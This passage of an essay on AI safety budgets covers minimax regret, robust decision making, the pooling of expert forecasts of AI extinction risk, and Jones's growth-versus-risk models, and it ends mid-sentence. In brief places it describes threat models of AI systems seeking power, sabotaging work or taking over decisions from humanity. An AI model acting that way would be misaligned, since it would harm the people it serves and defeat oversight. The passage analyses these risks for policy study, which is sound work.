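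The economist Charles Manski has done much to bring the rule into policy analysis. *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, 2021) applies it to disagreement between climate models. Researchers usually average the models' forecasts. Manski and his co-authors object that equal weights have no good justification, and that unequal ones are hard to choose because a model that fits past data well may still forecast badly. They keep six leading climate models separate and find the cheapest path of emission cuts under each. A path's regret is its extra cost if one of the other models is right.

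*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) added disagreement about the discount rate. It combined the six models with seven rates, from 1% to 7%, to produce 42 states. It then compared 43 policies, consisting of the best policy for each state and a policy of doing nothing. The policy with the smallest maximum regret was designed for a 2% discount rate and kept warming below 2°C under most assumptions about costs and damages.

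The rate falls so near the bottom of the range partly because of how discounting works. As in Weitzman's example, distant losses count for far more at 1% than at 7%, so mistakes look largest in the states with low rates, and minimax regret guards against the largest mistakes. The list of policies also left out compromise paths, which are best in no single state but tolerable in all of them, although a robust rule might well favour one.

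Under minimax regret, adding a plan that the rule rejects can, oddly, change which of the other plans it selects, as Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Suppose someone adds a plan to speed up AI to the worked example. It gains 1.60 years in the harmless state but loses 0.20 in the moderate state and 10.40 in the severe one. With odds of 60, 30 and 10%, its mean is −0.14, and its largest regret is 13.50, so neither rule would select it. But it raises the best possible result in the harmless state from zero to 1.60, which raises the largest regret from spending 5% to 2.10. The largest regret from spending 1% is still 2.00, so a government that follows minimax regret cuts its safety budget from 5% to 1%.

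A company that wants less safety spending can exploit this by getting its own plan onto the list, without persuading anyone that the plan is good. The practical approach that Dominitz and Manski (2026) defend in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* offers a partial reply. They want decision theory to improve the results of real decisions, and they see no value in consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake. On this view, if speeding up AI is possible, giving up its benefits is a real drawback of the 5% budget. The reply works when the list contains everything the government could do, but it fails when officials or lobbyists choose what goes on the list.

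### Choosing AI safety research by worst regret

Gan applies minimax regret to the division of an AI company's computing power. A regulator must set the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan describes 13 possible technologies, which differ in how productive safety work is, whether its results carry over to stronger models, whether it benefits from growth in total computing power, whether it also makes AI more capable, and whether the danger continues once AI reaches its final level. Regret is the probability of catastrophe under the chosen shares minus the lowest probability the regulator could have achieved if it had known the technology in advance.

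Without regulation, capability research takes 50% of computing power, safety 5% and customers 45%. Gan checked 11,804 ways to divide computing power among the three, allowing customers to lose at most 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the period of rapid progress. The best division depends on what happens to the computing power that capability research no longer needs when that period ends.

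| If customers can use the freed computing power | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 50% | 14.5% | 35.5% | 5.9 points |
| Not at all | 41% | 14% | 45% | 4.9 points |

In both cases the rule nearly triples safety research. In the ten technologies where safety work doesn't also make AI more capable, the regret is at most 0.15 percentage points, so a regulator loses almost nothing by committing early. Nearly all of the regret comes from technologies where safety work speeds up capability. Customers then lose fewer services, so an informed regulator would have chosen a safer rule. When customers can use the freed computing power at once, finding out in advance whether safety work speeds up capability would cut the largest regret from 5.9 percentage points to zero, while finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce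 it.

This result helps a regulator decide which question to study first. But a government that follows minimax regret spends where its choice makes the most difference, which can still leave catastrophe nearly certain. If the danger continues after the period of rapid progress, the chosen shares leave a 99.25% chance of catastrophe, and regret is zero only because no other feasible shares would do better. Gan also points out that differences in probability shrink as the probability nears 100%, so measuring regret by the underlying hazard could change the ranking.

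### Robust decision making

Maximin and minimax regret each pick one option from a table, whereas robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed, is a procedure for improving the options. Analysts begin with a few candidate plans and run each one through thousands of possible futures, without assigning probabilities to the futures. They then look for the conditions under which a plan fails, revise the plan to handle them, and test it again. Analysts who applied the method to the Colorado River tested strategies against 24,000 possible futures and scored each strategy on 26 measures, from water supply to recreation.

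Officials consider probabilities last, and they have to judge only whether the dangerous conditions are likely enough to matter. In the worked example, with the probability of the moderate state fixed at 30%, spending nothing is best on average if the probability of the severe state is below 2.3%. The 1% budget is best from there to 13.7%, and the 5% budget is best above that. Two advisers who put the probability of the severe state at 4% and 12% can therefore agree on spending 1% without settling their dispute.

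The editorial essay *Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change* (2000) makes an early argument for robust criteria. It observes that most predictions turn out badly and that people have always found ways to manage without them. Farmers, for example, have long relied on rules of thumb that work tolerably well in most weather.

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, tested the approach on a simulated lake. A town benefits from releasing pollution into the lake, but if pollution passes an unknown level, the water abruptly and irreversibly fills with algae. They compared maximising expected utility and following the precautionary principle with three robust approaches. The first gives up some performance under the best-guess assumptions to be less sensitive to them, the second looks for a plan that meets a minimum standard in as many futures as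 possible, and the third keeps options open. All three led to similar plans. They concluded that a robust plan can be better than the optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different plans to choose from.

As with AI, nobody can locate the lake's threshold or reverse the damage. But three fixed budgets are a poor set of plans by their standard. A richer set would include budgets that rise when warning signs appear, though their usefulness depends on how much a government can learn before it is too late.

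McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, define robustness as giving up a little expected performance for a much better result in the worst cases. In the worked example, moving from 1% to 5% lowers the mean by 0.088 years of consumption, or about a month, and gains two years in the severe state. The loss is small compared with that gain, but it is 96% of the expected gain from having a safety programme at all. The definition doesn't specify which comparison to use, so the analyst has to choose.

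### Precaution and resilience

Lawyers and policy writers who apply these ideas to AI usually do so without formulas. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) relies on the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures if delay could lead to irreversible harm. Experts disagree about the probability that AI causes human extinction but generally accept that it isn't zero. The paper argues that the principle is part of general international law, and that states therefore already have a duty, under the human right to life, to regulate AI to reduce the risk.

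A duty to act doesn't settle how much to spend, because the precautionary principle alone does not distinguish a 10% risk from a one-in-a-billion risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Almost every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk of serious harm, so a strict precautionary principle forbids them all. It seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. With AI, a government that slows development may delay a cure for a deadly disease or let a less careful country take the lead. Someone who thinks mainly about those dangers could cite precaution as a reason to speed up.

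Dominitz and Manski describe a narrower version of the principle, from Simon Grant and John Quiggin, that avoids this problem. It applies when people understand the consequences of one option well, while another is open to surprises that are mostly unpleasant. An analysis of only the known risks then makes the second option look better than it is. This version suits climate policy, where cutting emissions fast is the better understood option. It suits AI policy if going slowly is the option with few surprises, which is plausible for a pause of a few months but much less so for a ban that some countries ignore.

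Sunstein later discussed Wald's rule in *Maximin* (2020), including its use for emerging technologies. He thinks it usually makes for bad regulation, because removing the worst case can cost far more than it is worth. But he sees a place for it when regulators cannot assign probabilities, the worst outcome is terrible, and avoiding that outcome does not impose very high costs or sacrifice very large benefits. He adds that a new technology may also offer a small or unknown chance of something wonderful, which a regulator who looks only at the worst case will overlook.

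These conditions separate policies that people often group together as precautionary. Spending 1% of GDP on safety research gives up little, so maximin is a defensible reason for it if nobody can supply probabilities. Stopping AI development for decades might give up medical and economic gains as large as any in human history. Sunstein's conditions would then rule out maximin as the justification, and supporters of a long halt would have to argue that a catastrophe is likely enough to justify giving up those gains.

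The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for a different kind of robust policy. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters have neither comparable past events nor a tested theory to base estimates on, so their numbers are guesses that look more precise than they are. They conclude that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call the general aim resilience, which means accepting that some things will go wrong, limiting the damage and recovering quickly. They favour measures such as stronger computer security, protection for whistleblowers and better incident reporting. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because this would concentrate power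 and create single points of failure.

Their test is stricter than maximin or minimax regret, because a policy has to be worth funding even in the harmless state. Both safety budgets in the worked example fail it. Much of Shulman and Thornley's package would pass, since protection against pandemics is valuable whether or not AI is dangerous. Research on how to control AI systems far more capable than today's might fail, although it could be the most important spending in the severe state. A government that applied the test strictly would give up a gain of 3.10 years in the severe state to avoid a loss of 0.50 years in the harmless one.

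Critics can also object that nobody recovers from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a catastrophe needs a route, such as a computer attack on critical systems or an engineered disease, and that stronger defences along those routes help regardless of what the AI intends. That is a good reason to fund defences first, but a weaker reason to fund nothing else, because defences work only on routes that someone has thought of.

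### Probabilities by another name

Every robust rule needs a list of states, and choosing that list partly substitutes for assigning probabilities. In a medical example from Dominitz and Manski, a doctor has to choose between watching a patient and giving an aggressive treatment, and knows only that the probability of illness lies within a certain range. Under minimax regret, the doctor treats if the midpoint of the range is above the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile. A doctor who assumed that every probability in the range was equally likely, and then took the mean, would make the same choice.

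The result carries over to a small AI safety programme. In the corrected Jones model, the first dollar returns about 42 cents for each percentage point of baseline risk, so it breaks even at a risk of about 2.4%. If officials know only that the risk is between zero and 10%, spending the dollar loses at most $1, while withholding it could forgo a net gain of $3.20. Minimax regret therefore favours spending, though it would favour withholding if the top of the range were below 4.8%. Officials don't have to choose a probability distribution, but their decision now depends on the upper limit, and they have no better evidence for that than for a distribution.

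In their climate slides, Rezai and van der Ploeg compared carbon policies designed for DICE, for two other climate models, PAGE and FUND, and for the denier model. The PAGE policy, which starts at $47 per tonne of carbon, has the smallest maximum regret across all four models. Without the denier model, the FUND policy, which starts at $51, has the smallest maximum regret. Maximin favours the DICE policy, which starts at $76. The choice of rule changed the starting price much more than including the denier model did.

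The list of states matters more in the AI study. When customers cannot use the freed computing power, Gan's rule takes part of the safety budget from capability research. That would be the wrong source if safety research were less than about 14% as productive as the baseline. The rule is robust to all 13 technologies on the list, but none of them puts this productivity below 25%, so the list leaves out the case that would reverse the rule.

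Supporters of robust criteria reply that a range is easier for an analyst to specify than a full distribution, and that critics can see at once which states are missing. Dominitz and Manski go further and accept that membership of the list should be a matter of degree, so they give each state a weight between zero and one. Unlike probabilities, the weights need not add up to one, so raising one doesn't force the others down. They then multiply the regret in each state by its weight before finding the largest. In the worked example, with full weight on the other two states, minimax regret still leads to 5% if the severe state has a weight above 0.25, and to 1% if the weight is lower.

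The same change does not work for maximin, because if welfare is positive in every state, multiplying it by a weight of zero makes an impossible state look like the worst one. Even for regret, nobody has yet tested whether officials can choose these weights more reliably than they choose probabilities, though Dominitz and Manski plan to study this.

Their most useful addition is a weight for the possibility that the truth is not on the list. They consider the earlier minimax-regret studies of climate policy too optimistic for leaving out this possibility, since warming could exceed what any of the six models forecast. An analyst cannot say what would happen in a future that nobody has described, but may be able to put bounds on how much better one option would do than another.

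At the earlier odds of 60, 30 and 10%, the 1% budget does better than the 5% budget by 0.088 years on average. If the 5% budget would do at least two years better in the undescribed future, a weight of 0.044 on that future is enough to make the 5% budget the better choice. But some safety research could speed up dangerous capabilities, so the larger budget might also do worse. If it could do anywhere from two years better to one year worse, the two budgets can't be ranked at any weight above 0.044.

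## Which probability should stand for disagreeing experts

A government that maximises expected welfare needs a single figure for the baseline risk, and a government that follows a robust rule still needs a range. Experts' forecasts of that risk run from near 0% to near 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites two computer scientists: Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Common ways of averaging such forecasts can give answers that differ by a factor of five.

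### What the surveys found

Jones cites the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and put three versions of a question about extinction to different groups. The answers are now three years old, and only 15% of the people contacted took part.

The Forecasting Research Institute took a slower approach in its 2022 tournament, which Rose Hadshar describes. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) debated the risks in teams from June to October. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. It put a similar question to a new panel in May and June 2026, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress. *Views on AI Existential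 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a Harvard event whose audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control AI causes that outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
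| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause that outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | Same | 3% | – |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | – |
| 30 AI experts, 2022 | Same | 12% | – |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Same, if AI progress is slow | 2% | – |
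| Expert panel, 2026 | Same, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | – |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Adapted from the first question | 40–60% | 50.5% |

In the first row, the mean is more than three times the median. The half of respondents who answered 5% or less can add at most 2.5 points to that mean, so the other half's answers must average at least 27%. The Harvard audience's mean and median are roughly equal, but both are far above any other group's, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend such an event.

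The wording of the question also affects the answers. Researchers asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than those asked about extinction from AI in general, even though the first is one case of the second and so can't be more likely. Grace and colleagues also cite a related experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed nearly a million-fold between question formats, and were much lower when the question included examples of rare events. Lashkari lists "probability compression", the tendency to pull very small and very large probabilities towards the middle, among the survey's likely biases. This would inflate the answers of anyone who thinks the risk is tiny.

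### Three ways to pool four forecasts

Suppose four experts put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is 14%. The median, halfway between the two middle forecasts, is 3%.

Many forecasters prefer a third rule, the geometric mean of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 50% is odds of 1 and 5% is odds of about 0.053. Multiplying the four experts' odds and taking the fourth root gives odds of 0.027, or a probability of 2.6%. The table shows how each rule responds when one expert takes a more extreme view.

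| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 5 and 50% | 14.0% | 3% | 2.6% |
| 0.001, 1, 5 and 50% | 14.0% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 0.1, 1, 5 and 90% | 24.0% | 3% | 4.5% |

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the four experts has the correct model and nobody can tell which. There is a one-in-four chance that the risk is 50%, which adds 12.5 percentage points to the mean. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends this rule and starts from a simpler case where one expert says 10% and another says 1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. The arithmetic mean also keeps totals consistent. If experts forecast misuse of AI and loss of control separately, the two pooled risks sum to the pooled total, which isn't generally true of the other rules.

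The median protects against careless or self-interested forecasters, as it does with budgets, but it throws away any real knowledge behind an unusual view.

The geometric mean of odds treats each forecast as a measure of evidence. Moving a forecast from 1% to 0.1% divides the odds by about ten, so it takes roughly as much evidence as moving it from 10% to 1%. The two moves change the geometric mean by about the same factor, whereas the first hardly changes the arithmetic mean. If all four experts learn the same fact and multiply their odds by the same factor, the pooled odds change by that factor too. But a forecast close to zero has a very large influence on the result. If one expert says exactly zero, the pooled risk is zero whatever the others think.

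### The accuracy of pooled forecasts

Satopää and colleagues compared these rules in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), using forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. Raising the pooled odds to a power, which pushes the result away from 50%, improved accuracy further. They reasoned that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious.

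Results from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are similar. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions, with more weight on recent forecasts, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the arithmetic mean 0.122. With equal weights the scores were 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of rule.

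These differences are small, and they come mostly from questions unlike extinction. When forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the two means usually differ by no more than about three percentage points. Raising the odds to a power shows how poorly a rule can carry over from such questions to extinction. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 improved the Brier score only from 0.116 to 0.115 and worsened the score on a measure that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Applied to the four AI forecasts, the same adjustment turns 2.6% into 0.012%.

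The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 tournament questions with known answers. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than extending current trends. This is good evidence for pooling forecasts, but it doesn't test the median against the other rules.

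Results on the same questions do little to show whose forecasts to trust. Across four measures of AI progress, experts, who gave higher estimates of extinction risk, assigned the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. But over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate participants did not hold systematically different views on existential risk.

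In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider forecasts of AI existential risk to be guesses. They accept such forecasting as an academic activity but argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Pooling the forecasts does not answer this objection, since an average of guesses is still a guess. The objection is stronger against a ban on releasing open models, which is their example, than against paying for safety research, which restricts people only through the taxes that fund it.

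### One person's doubt and several people's forecasts

Much of the dispute over pooling comes from treating one person's uncertainty as if it were a disagreement among several people. Suppose an official has four models of AI risk, considers each equally likely to be right, and gets 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50% from them. The official's probability of catastrophe is

¼ × 0.1% + ¼ × 1% + ¼ × 5% + ¼ × 50% = 14%

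This follows from the rules of probability and leaves no room for a choice of average. If the official used the median instead, they would happily sell for $4 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, although by their own beliefs the ticket is worth $14. (People who are averse to ambiguity reject this step.)

The spread around the mean can still matter when someone faces the same unknown risk repeatedly. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 10%, the chance of surviving one year is 95%, the same as if the risk were known to be 5%. Over 20 years, the chance of survival is 56%, compared with 36% if the yearly risk were known to be 5%. A government can use the mean for a single choice about one period, but it can't simply compound that mean over many years.

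When the four numbers come from four experts, the best way to combine them depends on what each expert knows. Suppose everyone starts by estimating the risk at 1%, and two experts then each find a separate piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by ten. Both now say about 9%, so all three pooling rules give 9%, but someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would say about 50%. If the two experts had read the same study instead, 9% would be correct.

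AI experts have read many of the same arguments, so a thousand of them provide far less evidence than a thousand independent experts would. The mean of their forecasts therefore has no special authority. An official who thinks the expert at 50% has misjudged the problem can give that forecast less weight. If it gets a weight of 5% and the other three forecasts share the rest equally, the pooled risk is 4.4%. To reach the median of 3%, the official has to cut the weight to about 2%, which is close to dismissing the expert.

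Once the official has chosen a weight for each expert, the combined forecast again represents one person's uncertainty, and the weighted mean is the probability to act on. The main decision is how much weight to give the 50% forecast, and an official who uses the median by default makes that decision without realizing it.

### Chains of conditional probabilities

Some forecasters break the risk into steps and multiply the probabilities. The best-known example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the estimate covers the period up to 2070.

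| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that sometimes do | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
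| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Bates asked in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) what happens to such a chain when every step is uncertain. The method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord tried to explain why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. In their simplest example, the chance of a civilisation arising around a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor at 0.1 gives one chance in a billion per star, or an expected 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, so an empty galaxy looks practically impossible. When they sampled each factor from its range instead, about 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty.

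Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, asking for the probability of each step in a chain like Carlsmith's that assumes advanced AI is invented. Bates then simulated 5,000 worlds, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the answers. The risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was below 3% in about half of the worlds and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The geometric mean of odds across all the worlds was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying a single pooled answer for each step.

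Low-risk worlds are common because the total risk is a product of the steps' probabilities, and one low answer can lower it more than one high answer can raise it. Six steps at 60% each give a total risk of 4.7%. Lowering one step to 10% cuts the total to 0.8%, while raising one to 100% lifts it only to 7.8%. Bates concludes that the average risk is a poor guide to the world people probably live in, and that funders should work harder to find out whether that world is dangerous.

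Even if the claim about most worlds is true, 1.6% is the wrong figure for a budget. About 5% of the worlds have a risk of at least 50%, and these alone contribute at least about 2.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. The arithmetic mean across all the worlds is about 9.6%, and anyone who believes the simulation should base spending on that figure.

The comparison with aliens doesn't apply to an AI catastrophe that ends humanity, because that can happen only once, and the probability of a single event is the mean of the probabilities it might have. Whether a galaxy is empty depends on 100 billion attempts at the same unknown odds. All the stars in a simulated galaxy share the same nine factors, so if one factor is close to zero, nearly all of them will have no aliens. This is why sampling changes the chance of an empty galaxy, much as the spread mattered over 20 years of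 unknown risk.

Sampling each step separately also lowers the mean if people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others. Suppose one respondent gives 10% at each of three steps and another gives 90%. Their overall forecasts are 0.1% and 73%, which average 36.5%. Sampling their answers separately gives an average of 50% at each step and 12.5% overall. When Bates kept each person's answers together, the mean was about 17.3% instead of 9.6%, although missing answers may explain part of the gap. Bates found only modest correlations between most steps and expected the skewed pattern to remain despite them. This is plausible for the median but does not justify the lower mean.

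The 1.6% figure also depends on a few very low answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of answers at each step raises it to about 7%, so a funder who distrusts extreme forecasts would have more reason to raise the figure than to accept it.

### From a 3% risk to a 14% risk

Raising the pooled figure from 3% to 14% makes every dollar of safety spending 4.7 times as valuable, because the benefit in the Jones model is proportional to the baseline risk. The next table applies the three pooled figures to the corrected version of the model, treating each as the risk over ten years and keeping the other inputs at their central values. The last column also includes the smaller correction described earlier, which counts both income and the value of life in terms of GDP.

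| Pooled risk | Return on the first dollar | Best yearly budget | Best yearly budget, GDP throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (geometric mean of odds) | $1.11 | 1.2% of GDP | 0 |
| 3% (median) | $1.27 | 2.7% | 0 |
| 14% (arithmetic mean) | $5.92 | 19.4% | about 15% |

In the third column, the budget rises from about $830 billion a year at a 3% risk to $6 trillion at 14%. It grows proportionally more than the risk because the first 2.4 percentage points of risk justify no spending. Under the stricter accounting, which uses GDP throughout, the break-even risk is 3.6%, so the choice of pooling rule determines whether the government spends anything extra. The first dollar then returns $3.86 at a 14% risk and 83 cents at 3%, so a government that wanted only a small programme would face an easier choice at 14%.

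But few of the forecasts cover ten years. If the four experts were forecasting to 2100 and the risk were spread evenly over the period, 14% would come to about 2% a decade and 3% to about 0.4%. Both are below the break-even point, so none of the three rules would justify extra spending in the corrected model unless the government also counted future generations.

The risk is unlikely to be spread so evenly over time. If AI progress is rapid, the 2026 panel's median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so half of the risk up to 2100 falls before 2050. The average until 2050 is still only about 2.1% a decade, for an event that might kill a tenth of humanity instead of everyone. A government could change its budget more by asking experts directly about the next ten years than by switching from the median to the mean.

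## What the sampled ranges and models leave out

The choice of pooling rule and the choice of range can each change the baseline risk by a factor of five. In one variant, Jones raised the upper limit from 2% to 10% without citing new evidence, which multiplied the mean risk by five and raised the published average of the optima from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP.

### Uniform and log-uniform ranges

Jones's uniform ranges make intervals of equal width equally likely, so a range of 0 to 10% puts nine-tenths of the probability above 1%. A log-uniform range makes intervals equally likely if their endpoints have the same ratio, so a risk between 0.1% and 1% is as likely as one between 1% and 10%. For a log-uniform range from a to b, the median is √(ab) and the mean is (b − a)/ln(b/a). The table shows the corrected model's results for five ranges, with the other inputs sampled as before. The log-uniform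 rows are new calculations.

| Range for the baseline risk | Median risk | Mean risk | Optimum under uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 2% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Uniform, 0 to 10% | 5% | 5% | 4.3% of GDP |
| Log-uniform, 0.1 to 10% | 1% | 2.1% | about 0.2% |
| Log-uniform, 0.01 to 10% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Log-uniform, 0.1 to 50% | 2.2% | 8.0% | about 7% |

The second and third rows have the same upper limit, but the budget is about $1.3 trillion a year in one and about $60 billion in the other. A log-uniform range can't include zero, so the analyst also has to choose a floor, and lowering it from 0.1% to 0.01% is enough to eliminate the budget. Log-uniform sampling suits quantities whose order of magnitude is disputed, as it is for AI risk. But the analyst must still choose an upper limit of 10% or 50%, and that choice affects the result more than anything else in the table.

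The distribution assumed over the range matters just as much for effectiveness. If ξ, the share of the mitigable risk that spending a year of GDP would remove, is log-uniform from 0.001 to 0.99 instead of uniform, the average return on the first dollar falls from 49 cents to 12 cents for each percentage point of baseline risk. The mean risk would then have to exceed about 8.5%, up from 2%, before any extra spending paid for itself.

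### Inputs that rise and fall together

Jones also draws each input independently, so high-risk draws are no more likely than others to have ineffective spending. That may be wrong. If advanced AI turns out to be very hard to control, the risk will be high and safety research will achieve little, both for the same reason. The return on the first dollar is the baseline risk δ₀ times r, the return per percentage point of risk, and the mean of a product is

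E[δ₀r] = E[δ₀]E[r] + Cov(δ₀, r)

Drawing the inputs independently sets the last term, the covariance, to zero. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and ξ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. In the corrected model, r is about 14 cents or 98 cents. If the two inputs are independent, the first dollar returns $2.80 on average. If high risk always comes with low effectiveness, it returns $1.10 on average, although each input's average is the same.

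The correlation could also run the other way. If the risk is high because companies have skipped cheap precautions, early spending would achieve a lot, and the first dollar in the example would return $4.49.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, argues that AI is most likely to be dangerous in the same worlds where it makes people much richer. In those worlds survival is worth more and a dollar spent on safety is a smaller sacrifice, so including this link would raise the safety budget. The later spending model leaves it out by holding income at today's level in every draw.

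### Evidence on the effectiveness of spending

The spending paper cites no evidence for its values of effectiveness, and Jones ends his July 2025 slides by asking what evidence there is. His rule of thumb shows how poorly constrained those values are. It gives 1.8% of GDP in the paper, with an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, and the same figure in the slides, with an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%. Jones offers both as cautious lower bounds, but they imply very different levels of effectiveness for spending.

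Even the wide range for ξ barely reaches some informed opinions. At its upper limit of 0.99, with the other inputs at their central values, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost about $1.5 trillion, almost four times the price of Shulman and Thornley's package. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because most of that package is for other risks, where effective measures may be easier to find. Still, almost none of the ten million draws put the cost of reducing risk as low as Shulman and Thornley do.

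Asteroid defence has better evidence behind it, because NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022, showing that the method can work. Nobody can run the same test on an AI catastrophe, but researchers could measure some of the steps by which funding might reduce the risk. A funder could choose at random among applicants of similar quality, then have an independent team test whether the funded groups' methods catch more deliberately planted sabotage by AI systems than the unfunded groups' methods do. This would show how much detection improves per million dollars, but researchers would still need a model to estimate how much better detection lowers the probability of catastrophe.

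Forecasters could estimate the last step directly. The survey questions described earlier are about the size of the risk. A survey could also have forecasters estimate the risk if safety spending stays the same and the risk if it doubles. The same people would have to answer both questions, because differences of several percentage points between people would otherwise hide an effect of a tenth of a point. The answers would still be judgements, but they would be about the effect of spending on risk, which a budget depends on.

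### Accepting extinction risk for faster growth

Better ranges would not help if the model itself has the wrong form. Jones's 2023 paper, which appeared in a journal in 2024, asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In its simpler version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year it runs. If g is the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and v(c) the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption c, people should keep AI running until

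v(c) = g/δ

Jones puts v at 6 today, based on a year of life worth $250,000 and consumption of about $40,000. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, people should stop when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With log utility, where risk aversion is 1, v reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, v reaches 10 after consumption has grown by 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, and people should never start, whatever their risk aversion. Jones calls both yearly risks "completely made up".

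The richer version avoids that guess by calculating the largest one-time risk worth taking. For AI that brings 10% growth, the cutoff is 35% when risk aversion is close to 1, 4.9% when it is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3. (Jones's later slides give "2% or less" for both 2 and 3, which fits only the figure for 3.) With risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption raises the cutoff only to 7.1%, because this kind of utility function limits how much better off money can make anyone.

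If AI also halves the yearly death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years, the cutoffs at risk aversion of 2 and 3 rise to 29% and 26.5%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so people will accept some risk of death from AI in exchange for a lower risk of death from other causes. The effect of giving more weight to the future also depends on death rates. In the infinite-consumption case with risk aversion of 2, it lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves death rates alone, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves them.

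The paper gives a cutoff for each set of assumptions instead of sampling inputs, and leaves readers to compare the cutoff with their own estimate of the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* allows for growth without AI and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, Jones also warns that entrepreneurs who design AI may take gambles that the average person would refuse.

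### Paying to remove the risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the catastrophe into steps. AI that can do every job better than people arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, it fails to correct its goals when circumstances change with probability p₄. The probability of doom is then

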